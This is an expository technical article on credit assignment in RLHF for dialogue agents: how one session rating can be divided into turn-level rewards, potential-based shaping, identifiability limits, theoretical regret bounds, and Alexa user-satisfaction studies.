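# Turning Session-Level Human Ratings into Turn-Level Rewards for Dialogue Agents

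## The problem of one rating for a whole conversation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. Usually, people judge individual replies, and training makes the kind they favour more likely. But someone who has just finished talking to a dialogue agent can most easily give one score for the whole conversation. Training on such scores requires either turning each one into rewards for individual replies or finding a method that doesn't need those rewards.

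Suppose a man asks an agent to help him plan a dinner for a vegetarian guest. The first two of the agent's six replies settle the budget and the style of cooking. The third proposes a curry that contains fish sauce, the fourth apologises and replaces the recipe after he points out the mistake, and the last two deal with shopping and timing. He rates the conversation 4 out of 5. Anyone who reads the transcript will guess that he took off a point for the third reply, but the rating alone does not establish this. He may have found the shopping list too long, or he may never give a 5. It is also unclear what reward the fourth reply should get, since it was good but necessary only because the third was bad.

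A session is one complete conversation between a user and the agent, and a turn is one reply by the agent. The dinner conversation is therefore a session of six turns, with the man's own messages counted as context, and the 4 is its session rating. In the notation used here, s_t is the conversation before turn t, a_t is the reply at that turn, and T is the number of turns. The policy, π, is the dialogue model treated as a function that maps s_t to a probability for every possible reply. A reward r_t is a number attached to turn t, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the session, r_1 + … + r_T. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the return with a discount factor, which can make later rewards count for less; a factor of 1 gives the plain sum. Without further processing, the man's rating gives the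 dinner session rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4. A reward model is a learned function that scores a reply in its context and is used in place of the human during training.

### How RLHF uses judgments of single replies

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic pipeline as three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model. Much later work builds on the recipe for InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

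For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations of good answers, using some 13,000 prompts, and then had the labelers rank between four and nine replies to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs. The reward model r takes a prompt x and a reply y and returns a number, and training fits these numbers to the pairs through the formula

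P(reply A preferred to reply B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Two replies with equal rewards have even odds; a lead of one point means that a labeler should prefer the leading reply about 73% of the time. The judgments are noisy even at this level. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

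In the last step the policy writes replies to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy. PPO does not work from the raw score. A second network, the value function, predicts what the score will be, and the difference between outcome and prediction is the advantage, A. A positive advantage makes the reply more probable in future and a negative one makes it less probable. PPO also limits how far the policy moves on one batch of replies. Let ρ be the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) under the updated policy, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the reply. PPO maximises

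min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where the clip function holds ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a token in a good reply gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in a bad reply none once its probability has fallen by 20%.

Many small updates can still carry the policy a long way, and this is a danger because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want. A policy that optimises it hard enough will produce replies that score well and that people do not like. The pipeline therefore subtracts a penalty for departing from the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, π_ref. The quantity to maximise becomes the average, over prompts and replies, of

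r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the size of the penalty. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of training methods, used β = 0.05. With that value, a reply that the new policy is 20 times as likely to produce as the old one has 0.05 × ln 20, or about 0.15, subtracted from its reward. The paper lowered β to 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models, in line with earlier findings that better reward models are harder to exploit.

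All of these formulas contain or depend on r(x, y), the score for a single reply. In InstructGPT's training, the episode ended once the reward model had scored the reply, and the next episode began with another customer's prompt. Lambert lists among the main differences from ordinary reinforcement learning that the reply does not determine the next prompt and the horizon is usually one step. This single-turn optimisation trains the model to maximise each reply's reward without regard to later turns. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction with language models, also places reinforcement learning's early successes in the single-turn setting, whereas real conversations often run over several turns.

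The prompt x can contain a long conversation, so the pipeline can train replies in context. But somebody has to judge the reply at the end of that context. According to Lambert, annotators of multi-turn data normally judge only the reply to the final prompt. When they judge every turn, the conversation traditionally continues from the reply they chose. The dinner session supplies six contexts and six replies, and the pipeline needs a rating for each reply, but it has only one rating for the whole session. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) starts from this problem. Developers can gather session scores at scale but cannot use them directly in an RLHF pipeline that requires turn-level signals.

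### What speaks for session ratings

Session ratings are easy to collect because a developer only has to ask ordinary users one question after the conversation. Lee and colleagues trained their reward model on recorded video conversations that lasted 31.3 minutes on average. Asking for a rating after every reply would have repeatedly interrupted the speakers and changed the conversations the developer wanted to learn from. The person who rates a session is also normally the person the conversation was for. InstructGPT's labelers, by contrast, judged replies to prompts that others had often written, and OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that they could misread what the writer intended.

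A less obvious attraction of rating the whole conversation is that the rating includes effects of a reply that appear only later. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sales agent that opens with too high a price. The move looks bad on its own, but it may be part of a strategy that raises the final price. In the paper's other example, a chatbot can answer a query at once or ask the user for more details. A rater who sees only that turn can hardly know which is better, because it depends on how the user responds and what the chatbot then does with the response.

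These arguments rely on examples and don't measure how often turn ratings mislead in practice. They also apply mainly to ratings made during the conversation. A rater who reads the finished transcript can judge the clarifying question at turn 2 after seeing the answer at turn 3. But that rater has to make T judgments per session, which is the expense that a single rating avoids.

### One turn's share of the rating

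Working out how much each turn contributed to the outcome of a session is an instance of temporal credit assignment, a general problem in reinforcement learning that goes back to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. Pignatelli and colleagues describe it as learning to associate actions with distant outcomes. It is hard in real tasks because feedback comes late and carries little information about which actions caused it, so a lucky success looks the same as an earned one. As tasks get longer and more complex, each action also affects a smaller part of the outcome.

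A simple calculation shows how fast that part shrinks. Let the rating be a sum of contributions, one from each turn:

R = c_1 + c_2 + … + c_T.

If the contributions of the T turns are independent and each has variance v, their variances add, so the rating has variance Tv and each turn accounts for v/(Tv) = 1/T of it. The correlation between one turn's contribution and the rating is the square root of this share, 1/√T.

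The same assumptions give a rough estimate of how much data is needed to detect a change at a single turn. Suppose a typical third reply is replaced with one that is better by one standard deviation (√v), and we compare the average rating of n sessions with the change and n without it. The averages should differ by √v, and the standard error of the difference is about √(2Tv/n). For the difference to be twice its standard error, n must be 8T.

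| | T = 6 | T = 160 |
|---|---|---|
| One turn's share of the variation in the rating (1/T) | 16.7% | 0.6% |
| Correlation between one turn and the rating (1/√T) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Sessions needed in each group (8T) | 48 | 1,280 |

The dinner conversation has six turns. A session of 160 turns lasts a little over half an hour at five replies a minute. A single reply noticeably affects the rating of the short session but has almost no noticeable effect on the rating of the long one, where it is one of 160.

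Real ratings are probably worse than this because they also vary for reasons unrelated to the agent. If the rater's mood and habits account for half of the variation, the shares fall to 8.3% and 0.3%. Ratings can also cluster near the top of the scale. In the conversations that Lee and colleagues used, about three quarters of the scores were between 70 and 100, which leaves few bad sessions to learn from.

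That calculation is for a single turn in a single position. A reward model has an easier task because it learns one function for all turns, so it can detect the agent's habits. Suppose that an agent gives a vague reply at one turn in ten, at random, and that each vague reply lowers the rating by the same amount, d. The number of vague replies then varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 0.73 when T is 6 and 3.8 when T is 160. The variation from all other causes grows in the same proportion, from 2.4√v to 12.6√v, so the ratio of signal to noise is 0.3 × d/√v in both cases. A recurring fault is therefore no harder to find in long sessions than in short ones, but the effect of a rare reply that mattered once is lost in the noise. This all assumes that the turns' contributions add up, which the example of the fish sauce and its correction already makes doubtful.

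Language-model agents that browse the web or write software have the same problem on a larger scale. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes agent sessions of 10 to more than 100 turns, with a reward only at the end. If every action gets equal credit and a task fails because of one wrong step at turn 3, the dozens of correct steps after it receive the same penalty. In the dinner session, the bad reply gets undeserved credit instead, since the fish-sauce reply receives the same 4 as the replies around it.

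### Three responses and two tests

Researchers have responded to the problem in three ways. Broadcasting gives every turn the whole session rating as its training target, so all six replies about the dinner count as 4s. Reward redistribution divides the rating among the turns, usually so that the shares add up to it, for instance by giving 0.8 to each of five replies and 0 to the one with the fish sauce. Whole-session training optimises the policy for the outcomes of complete conversations without dividing the feedback among turns. Lang and colleagues do this with preferences between pairs of conversations.

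Evaluating a method that produces turn rewards means checking both whether the rewards are right and whether the trained policy is better. The rating alone isn't enough to check the rewards, because countless other divisions also add up to 4, including one that gives the apology the 0. Checking them requires separate evidence about the turns, such as people's judgments of individual replies, or results on an artificial task in which the experimenter knows what each step contributed. Checking the policy requires new conversations with the trained model, compared with conversations with the same model before training or after training on a simpler reward. The choice of judge matters a good deal, because a simulated user or a language model acting as judge may favour replies that a person would not.

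Whether turn-level rewards are accurate and whether training on them produces a better agent are separate questions. If highly rated sessions contain more polite replies, even broadcasting, which gives every turn the session's rating, will train the agent to be polite. Users may like the result even though the rewards for particular turns were mostly wrong. Training on accurate rewards can also fail, because PPO may exploit small errors in the reward model fitted to them, or because the agent may learn to maximize the reward at each turn in ways that leave the user worse off three turns later.

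## What a session rating determines about individual turns

A single session rating can be divided among the session's turns in countless ways. Many rated sessions can narrow the possibilities if the same kinds of reply occur in different combinations. Replies in free conversation seldom recur exactly, so the turn-level rewards depend heavily on how a method generalizes from one reply to another.

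### Fitting turn rewards to session ratings

Additive decomposition starts from the assumption that every turn has a reward r(s_t, a_t) and that the session rating R is the sum of these rewards plus noise. It then searches for the function r with the smallest value of

L(r) = mean over sessions of (R − Σ_t r(s_t, a_t))².

In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) treat inferring turn rewards from session ratings as a linear regression. Each session is a row of counts showing how often each combination of situation and action occurred. The rating is the number to predict, and the turn rewards are the coefficients.

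A small example shows how this can work without anyone rating a single turn. An agent has three kinds of turn, A, B and C, each worth the same wherever it occurs, and every session contains two of them. Users give these ratings:

A + B = 6, A + C = 4, B + C = 4.

Adding the three equations counts each type twice, so 2(A + B + C) = 14 and A + B + C = 7. Subtracting each session's rating from this total gives C = 1, B = 3 and A = 3. Only these values bring the loss to zero. With noisy ratings, the same calculation works on averages. The estimate of A is half of (first average + second average − third average), and its standard error is about 0.87 times that of one average.

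Now suppose every session also begins with a greeting, G, and ends with a farewell, F, and the ratings rise to 7, 5 and 5. The old values still fit if G + F = 1, but so do A = 4, B = 4, C = 2 and G + F = −1, because adding 1 to each middle turn and subtracting 2 from the greeting leaves every total unchanged. A session of a different length removes this ambiguity. If a session with only a greeting, one A turn and a farewell is rated 4, then B = 3, because adding B raises the rating to 7. Likewise, C = 1, because adding C raises it to 5. The session with B and C then gives G + F = 1, so A = 3.

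The session ratings still don't determine separate values for the greeting and the farewell. Values of 0.5 and 0.5, 1 and 0, or 10 and −9 all give the same totals, and collecting more sessions will not help as long as each contains exactly one greeting and one farewell. In general, we cannot use the ratings to detect a change to the turn rewards that adds up to zero in every session.

Efroni and colleagues use regularised least squares, which adds a small penalty for large rewards and so always returns a single answer. For the greeting and farewell, that answer is close to 0.5 each. If the short session is missing, a very small penalty produces A = B = 1.8, C = −0.2 and G = F = 1.7. These values fit all three ratings exactly, but the greeting gets almost as much credit as the best replies, and C now looks slightly harmful. A is still 2 points better than C, so the differences between the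 middle turns are unchanged. The error would not affect an agent that only had to choose between A and C, but an agent that could leave out the C turn would wrongly conclude that it should.

### Moving reward between turns

There is a systematic way to change turn rewards without changing the total. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which modifications of a reward leave the best policy as it was. Their answer uses a potential, Φ, which attaches a number to every stage of a task. In a conversation, potential-based shaping replaces each reward by

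r′_t = r_t + Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t),

where s_{T+1} is the finished conversation. Summing over the session gives

Σ r′_t = Σ r_t + [Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + [Φ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + … + [Φ(s_{T+1}) − Φ(s_T)].

Every intermediate potential occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes to

Σ r′_t = Σ r_t + Φ(s_{T+1}) − Φ(s_1).

If Φ is zero at the start and at the end, the total reward is unchanged. In the dinner conversation, setting Φ to −1 while the recipe contains fish sauce moves one point from the third reply to the fourth, which replaced the recipe. With a discount factor γ, the term added to each turn's reward is γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t).

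The same cancellation explains why shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. From turn t onward, the shaped rewards add up to the original ones minus Φ(s_t), whatever the agent does next. All the replies available at turn t therefore lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. *Reward Shaping* (2023), a set of course notes, proves this for tasks of fixed length by working backwards from the last step, and adds that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. The notes trace a similar result to a 1975 paper by Porteus. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that any other added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer can assume more about the task.

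A bonus without this structure can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen's lecture slides on the paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), cite a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A potential-based bonus would have subtracted as much reward when the agent rode away from the goal as it added when the agent rode towards it. A dialogue agent that earned a bonus for every corrected mistake, and lost nothing for making one, would have a similar incentive to make mistakes and then correct them.

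### Conversations that never repeat

The example with A, B and C worked because the types recurred. In a dialogue, the whole history would have to recur, but conversations that begin alike soon diverge. Even if users had only 20 possible messages and the agent only 20 possible replies, there would be 400⁵ (about 10 trillion) possible conversations of five exchanges.

If no dialogue history appears twice in the data, every turn has its own unknown reward. A dataset of 500 six-turn sessions then has 3,000 unknowns and 500 equations, which leaves 2,500 degrees of freedom. Giving each turn a sixth of its session's rating brings the loss to zero, but so does giving the whole rating to the last turn. A perfect fit is therefore not evidence that the right turns received the credit.

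Rating every possible conversation would not remove the problem. Take two decompositions, r and r′, that agree on the total of every session, and let the potential after turn t be the running difference between them:

Φ(s_{t+1}) = (r′_1 − r_1) + … + (r′_t − r_t).

Φ is a valid potential because s_{t+1} contains the whole history. It is zero at the start, before any turn, and zero at the end, because the two decompositions have the same total. Φ changes by r′_t − r_t at turn t, so shaping with it turns one decomposition into the other. Even with exact ratings of all conversations, the developer could therefore still choose any potential that is zero at the start and end.

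Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove corresponding theorems for a broad class of tasks. Someone who knows the exact return of every possible trajectory (a complete sequence of situations and actions) can recover the reward only up to potential-based shaping with a potential of zero at the start, and cannot recover the rewards of steps that no trajectory can reach. Comparisons between complete trajectories reveal slightly less, even in unlimited numbers, because the potential at the start can then be any constant. The theorems concern tasks with finitely many states, discounted rewards and no fixed end, so the direct argument for conversations is useful alongside them.

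A reward model for dialogue is normally a neural network, which gives similar rewards to similar replies in similar contexts rather than storing a separate number for every history. A hundred differently worded clarifying questions can therefore act as one recurring type, which makes the regression workable. It also means that the network's inductive biases determine which of the decompositions that fit the ratings it learns. A network whose only input is the reply must give identical replies the same reward, whatever came before them. If the input includes the turn's position, the network can assign all the credit to the last turn, while a penalty on large rewards spreads the credit across turns. Algorithms such as RUDDER and randomized return decomposition add further biases.

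Testing the reward model on new sessions doesn't show whether its turn-level rewards are right, because the test compares only session totals. A model that assigns 10 to greetings and −9 to farewells can predict new ratings perfectly as long as each session contains one of each. Once training has changed the agent, its conversations may contain situations that the data never covered. Skalse and colleagues note that a reward learned in one environment and used in another with very different reachable states depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its built-in preferences among rewards that fit the data equally well.

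### Asking first or advising first

How the developer uses the rewards determines whether this ambiguity does any harm. For example, suppose a traveller wants to know which rail pass to buy. The agent can ask about his route and then recommend a pass, or it can recommend one immediately and revise its advice when the route comes up. Sessions that begin with the question get a 5, and sessions that begin with advice get a 3. Each session has two turns, and all the decompositions in the table fit the ratings exactly.

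| Where the credit goes | Ask, then recommend | Recommend, then revise | What single-turn optimisation learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference credited to the opening reply | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 | To ask first |
| Difference credited to the later reply | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 | No preference |
| Question earns nothing | 0 + 5 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 | To advise first |

With whole-session optimisation, the agent learns to ask in every row because asking leads to a 5 rather than a 3. Single-turn optimisation uses only the reward for the opening reply, so the agent learns to ask only when that reply gets the credit. If both openings receive a reward of 1, the reward favours neither, and the KL penalty will tend to keep the agent close to its previous behaviour. If the question receives no reward, the agent learns the opening that leads to a 3.

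Each of these rows is a defensible reading of the conversations. Somebody who judged the second replies by how well they suited the traveller might well give the informed recommendation a 4 and the revision a 2. Those scores may be fair, but training on them still wouldn't teach the agent to ask. A potential of 2 after the question, and 0 at every other stage, converts this division into the one that credits the opening reply.

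The two kinds of optimisation differ in the discount factor γ, which is 0 for single-turn optimisation. In the bottom row, asking is worth 5γ and advising is worth 1 + 2γ, so asking is better when γ is above one third. Skalse and colleagues find that the ambiguity in most of the data sources they study does not matter for computing an optimal policy in the same environment. But their optimal policies take future rewards into account, so this finding does not extend to training each reply on its own reward.

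Some potentials do make single-turn optimisation safe. Klassen points out that if Φ equals the highest return still obtainable from each stage, every optimal future value becomes zero and learning becomes easy. In the bottom row of the table, 5 points are still obtainable at the start, 5 after the question and 2 after advice. The shaped reward is therefore 0 + 5 − 5 = 0 for asking and 1 + 2 − 5 = −2 for advising, and both second turns get 0. An agent that optimises only its next reply will now ask. Both totals are 5 lower than the ratings because the potential at the start is 5, but this affects both openings equally. However, computing this potential requires knowing how well each conversation can still turn out, which is most of what the developer wanted to learn. An approximation may still help, and Klassen suggests looking for one.

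### Three quantities under one name

The term "turn reward" can refer to at least three quantities, and a number that is correct as one may be wrong as another.

A share, r_t, is a part of the rating. The shares of a session add up to R, and additive decomposition estimates them.

An expected final rating is the average rating of sessions in which the agent gives reply a_t in context s_t and then continues with its usual policy:

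Q_t = E[R | s_t, a_t].

The change in the expected rating compares this with the expectation just before the reply:

A_t = Q_t − V_t, where V_t = E[R | s_t].

Skalse and colleagues give the general definitions, under the usual names of Q-function, value function and advantage function. Their definitions reduce to these formulas when the rating is the only reward and there is no discounting. PPO uses an estimate of A_t as its advantage.

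In the traveller example, suppose the agent currently asks first in half of its sessions, so the expected rating at the start is 4. With these shares, the opening reply receives credit.

| | Ask, then recommend | Sum | Recommend, then revise | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the rating | 3, 2 | 5 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| Expected final rating | 5, 5 | 10 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| Change in expected rating | +1, 0 | +1 | −1, 0 | −1 |

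Broadcasting belongs in the middle row, because the prediction of R with the smallest squared error is its average for the given context and reply, which is Q_t. The broadcast numbers are wrong as shares of the rating, since they count it once per turn, but they can still be useful for single-turn optimisation. Between two replies to the same context, the one with the higher expected rating leads to better sessions, as long as the agent behaves as before in the rest of the conversation. Adding the numbers up for whole-session optimisation would teach the agent to prolong conversations, because a twelve-turn session with an expected rating of 3 would collect 36 points, while a six-turn session with an expected rating of 5 would collect only 30.

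The change in expected rating ranks the replies to one context in the same order, because V_t is the same for all of them. It also removes the influence of how well the conversation was already going, so that a good reply to an angry user can have a positive change and a low expected rating. With V_{T+1} defined as the rating itself, the changes account for the session as follows:

R − V_1 = Σ_t (Q_t − V_t) + Σ_t (V_{t+1} − Q_t).

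The last sum contains the surprises from the user, whose next message after each reply raises or lowers the expectation. These surprises average out to zero, so the sum of the changes equals, on average, the amount by which a new policy's ratings exceed those of the policy for which the expectations hold. The change is therefore suitable for both kinds of optimisation if the estimates are good.

Which turn gets credit depends on when a method measures the expected rating. If it subtracts the expected rating after one reply from the expected rating after the next, a user's thanks for turn 3 will count in favour of turn 4. Expected ratings and their changes also depend on the agent's later behaviour. The question about the route is worth a 5 only because the agent goes on to use the answer, so a developer who changes how the agent recommends passes has to re-estimate the value of asking it.

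### What theory guarantees

Theorists have studied how well an agent can learn when it receives only one number per session. They mostly measure success by regret, which is the best policy's expected return minus that of the policy in use, summed over all sessions.

Efroni and colleagues assume that every session has the same length, H, and that the same S states and A actions recur from session to session, where S and A are finite. Each combination of state and action has a reward between 0 and 1, drawn independently from a fixed distribution. At the end of a session, the agent sees the sum of the rewards and the list of what it did. If the agent knows the probabilities of moving from one state to another, its regret after K sessions grows at most in proportion to SAH√K, apart from logarithmic factors. The algorithm with this guarantee is computationally hard to run, but a practical variant,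 which adds random noise to the estimated rewards and plans using these noisy estimates, has a bound of (SA)^{3/2}H√K. When the agent must also learn the transition probabilities, the bound becomes S²A^{3/2}H^{3/2}√K, provided that SA is at least H.

In all three cases the average shortfall per session shrinks like 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many sessions. This guarantee applies to the policy, not to each turn reward. Efroni and colleagues bound the error of their estimate with most weight on combinations of turns that appear often in the data. The split of reward between greeting and farewell can stay wrong forever without adding to the regret.

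Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, consider a single binary label per session, such as a thumbs-up, and don't assume that the individual turns have rewards. Instead, they describe the whole session by a list of known features, φ, and assume that

P(thumbs-up) = σ(w · φ),

where w is an unknown list of weights and σ is again the logistic function. A feature may describe a combination of turns, for instance a question followed by advice that uses the answer. Even when the features simply add up over turns, the logistic function makes a turn's effect depend on the rest of the session. A turn that raises w · φ by 1 lifts the chance of a thumbs-up from 50% to 73% in a middling session, but only from 95% to 98% in one that is already going well.

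Their main algorithm has regret proportional to √N after N sessions, but it may be infeasible to compute. They also give an efficient algorithm, whose regret grows faster, as N^{2/3}. It requires assuming that the features add up over turns and that some policy can explore every direction in feature space. As in Efroni and colleagues, states and actions are finite and all sessions are equally long.

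Open-ended dialogue violates several of these conditions at once. Whole histories do not recur, so S is enormous and any bound that grows with S is too loose to be useful. Developers don't have a list of features known to determine the rating. Exploring every direction would mean giving real users replies that the developer expects to be bad. Users also end sessions when they like, and the varying length is a problem because a rating scale has a maximum and a sum of rewards doesn't. If a six-turn and a thirty-turn session both get a 4, the average reward per turn is 0.67 in the first and 0.13 in the second. To fit both ratings, an additive model has to give lower rewards to replies in long conversations or negative rewards to some of them. It is also an open empirical question whether people form ratings by anything like addition.

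More recent theory drops the requirement that the number of states be small. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study learning from a fixed collection of sessions and fit rewards with the least-squares loss L(r). They assume that the model can represent the true reward, with a similar condition on its value estimates. Their method needs on the order of H⁴C/ε² sessions, ignoring logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the best policy's return, which is one factor of H more than with a reward at every step. They also prove that no method can avoid the H⁴, even in tasks with two actions and no randomness in what happens next, so the extra factor comes from compressing H rewards into one number.

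The quantity C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the best policy reaches a state and takes an action to how often the old agent that produced the data did so. For dialogue this is a severe condition if the state is the full history. If at every turn the best policy gives a reply that the old agent gave one time in ten, the ratio is 10 after one turn and a million after six. Ren and Xie mention weaker notions of coverage that test only the distinctions the model can represent, which again rely on the network to treat different histories as alike.

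Their result also requires that the expected rating be a sum. They show that if a session counts as successful only when every step succeeds, any method may need a number of sessions proportional to 2^H. A restaurant booking is such a task, since one wrong detail spoils it. An agent that picks at random between a right and a wrong reply at each of 20 turns succeeds about once in a million sessions, and a failure doesn't reveal which replies were wrong.

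Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that gathers new sessions as it learns. They also find that a single outcome per session can be enough, under conditions on coverage and on what the model can represent. In some two-step tasks, however, learning from outcomes takes exponentially more sessions than learning from step-by-step rewards, and the exponent grows with the number of parameters in the reward. Their algorithm fits the rewards and the value estimates jointly. They show that fitting a reward model first and then planning with it, as RLHF ordinarily does, can trap the agent where it collects no informative data, so that in the worst case no number of sessions is enough. This worst case is artificial and does not show that dialogue training fails in this way, but it is a reason to keep collecting ratings from the updated agent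 instead of relying on a reward model fitted once.

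## How session ratings relate to the quality of turns

Researchers can test the assumption behind additive decomposition with user data, most directly when the data include judgments of single replies as well as ratings of whole sessions. In these data, better replies go with higher session ratings, but the session ratings are not a simple sum of reply quality, and they depend a good deal on who is rating.

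### Length and rating

If the average reply adds something to a rating, long conversations should get higher ratings than short ones. In *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems*, Choi, Ahmadvand and Agichtein (2019) report a correlation of only 0.095 between length and rating, so length accounts for about 0.9% of the variation in ratings. Their data come from a socialbot, a program for open-ended chat, that they ran in Amazon's Alexa Prize competition. Over two weeks in August 2018, customers chose to rate 5,044 conversations from 1 to 5 after finishing them. These conversations averaged 18 turns, with a standard deviation of 15.8, and some lasted more than 100.

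A plain sum of turn scores cannot produce this correlation between conversation length and rating. The average rating was about 3.5, so a sum starting from zero would have to grow by about 0.19 points per turn. A conversation 16 turns longer than average should then score about 3 points higher, and any conversation longer than 26 turns should exceed the scale's maximum. The correlation implies that 16 extra turns go with a difference of only 0.14 points.

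One fix is to start every session from a baseline, b, so that R = b + Σ_t r_t, with turn rewards that average about zero. An ordinary reply then leaves the rating unchanged. But if the turns contribute independently, their variances still add up, so ratings of 72-turn conversations should have twice the standard deviation of ratings of 18-turn ones. A scale from 1 to 5 leaves little room for that, because the standard deviation can't exceed 2 and the socialbot's ratings already had one of 1.4.

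Another fix is to treat the rating as an average of turn scores, R = (q_1 + … + q_T)/T. The rating then no longer depends on the number of turns, but each reply's share is q_t/T, which depends on how long the conversation continues afterwards. A reward model given only the conversation so far therefore cannot compute that share, although a developer can once the session is over. An average also penalises an adequate reply in an otherwise excellent conversation, even if the user needed it.

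Length may still matter to users despite its low correlation with ratings. People who dislike a conversation may leave early, which would make longer conversations rate higher, while people who can't get what they want may stay and repeat themselves, which would make longer conversations rate lower. The two effects could largely cancel out. The correlation also covers only customers who chose to leave a rating.

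### What a 3 means

Choi and colleagues also wanted to know which ratings came from satisfied users. A small minority of raters had explained their score in a comment. The researchers randomly sampled 20 of these comments for each rating level, and one annotator labelled each as satisfied or dissatisfied.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all rated conversations | 13% | 15% | 18% | 19% | 34% |
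| Comments labelled dissatisfied | 100% | 100% | 80% | 40% | 15% |

A developer who treats 3 as neutral because it is the middle of the scale would misread most of these users. The steps between ratings are also unequal. Going from 1 to 2 changes nothing in the bottom row, while going from 3 to 4 halves the share of dissatisfied comments. Additive decomposition minimises squared error, which counts both steps as one point. Choi and colleagues avoided the problem by splitting the ratings into two classes at 3.5.

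These percentages are rough. The 15% is three comments out of 20, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. People who write comments may also differ from people who only pick a number, and someone who gives a 5 may still use the comment to mention a fault.

### Predicting the whole from the parts

*Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas, 2019) reports both kinds of judgment from Alexa users, collected in separate studies. In the first study, eight people pursued 30 set goals. For half of the goals they rated each reply on its own from 1 to 5, and for the other half they rated the conversation so far after every turn.

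Three annotators then scored the "response quality" of the individually rated replies from 1 (the system failed to understand the request) to 5 (it satisfied the request completely and efficiently). They could consider the whole conversation, including the user's reaction. Their average score correlated at 0.76 with the users' own turn ratings. Three other annotators, who rated the conversation so far, reached only 0.32 and agreed poorly with one another. Outsiders can apparently judge whether a reply met a request much better than they can track a user's accumulated mood. But the 0.76 correlation is between two judgments of the same turn, so it is not evidence about how turns combine into a session rating.

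In the second study, ten people, half of them new to the functions they were using, worked on 40 goals and gave 1,042 ratings of complete dialogues. The researchers trained a model to predict these ratings from features such as the speech recogniser's confidence and from the average turn rating predicted by their first model. On a random tenth of the data, predicted and actual ratings had a correlation of 0.60, which leaves about 64% of the variation unexplained.

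Without the average turn rating, the correlation was 0.58, and the margin of error on both figures is about 0.1. The turn ratings helped more with the simpler task of separating satisfactory from unsatisfactory dialogues, where accuracy rose from 68% to 79%. The average turn rating was the model's most important feature, so the other features probably carry much of the same information. Since the split was random, the test ratings came from the same ten people as the training ratings, and the model may do worse at predicting other people's ratings.

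The follow-up paper *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) argues that users give some turns more weight than others, whereas an average weights them all equally. In its example, a user is booking a cab. The system asks for a time and then asks the user to confirm a $50 ride. The user cancels, but the system books the cab anyway. The turns score 5, 5 and 1, which averages 3.7, but the overall rating is 1.

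The example is evidence against equal weights, but it is consistent with additive rewards. Unlike a quality score, a reward measures how much a reply changed the rating, so a decomposition can give the booking a large negative reward. Additivity fails only if a reply's effect depends on the other replies, for instance if a second blunder lowers the rating less because the first has already ruined the conversation.

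To let the weights vary, the 2020 model predicts a rating for every turn and combines the predictions using attention, which learns how much weight to give each one. The data were 3,129 Alexa sessions, with expert scores for each turn and users' ratings of the whole conversation. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.63 for the earlier approach, which used a plain average. The unequal weights may not explain the improvement, because the new model also used a richer representation of the text. A network with that representation but no turn ratings reached 0.66, and the margins of error, about 0.06 each, overlap.

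The learned weights were also nearly equal. In a sample dialogue of 12 turns, where equal weights would be 0.083, they ranged from 0.073 for a good reply to 0.090 for the worst ones. As Bodigutla and colleagues (2020) say, the model weighs failures more heavily, but the difference in this dialogue was at most 23%, which is far too small to turn scores of 5, 5 and 1 into a rating of 1.

### The worst turn and the last turn

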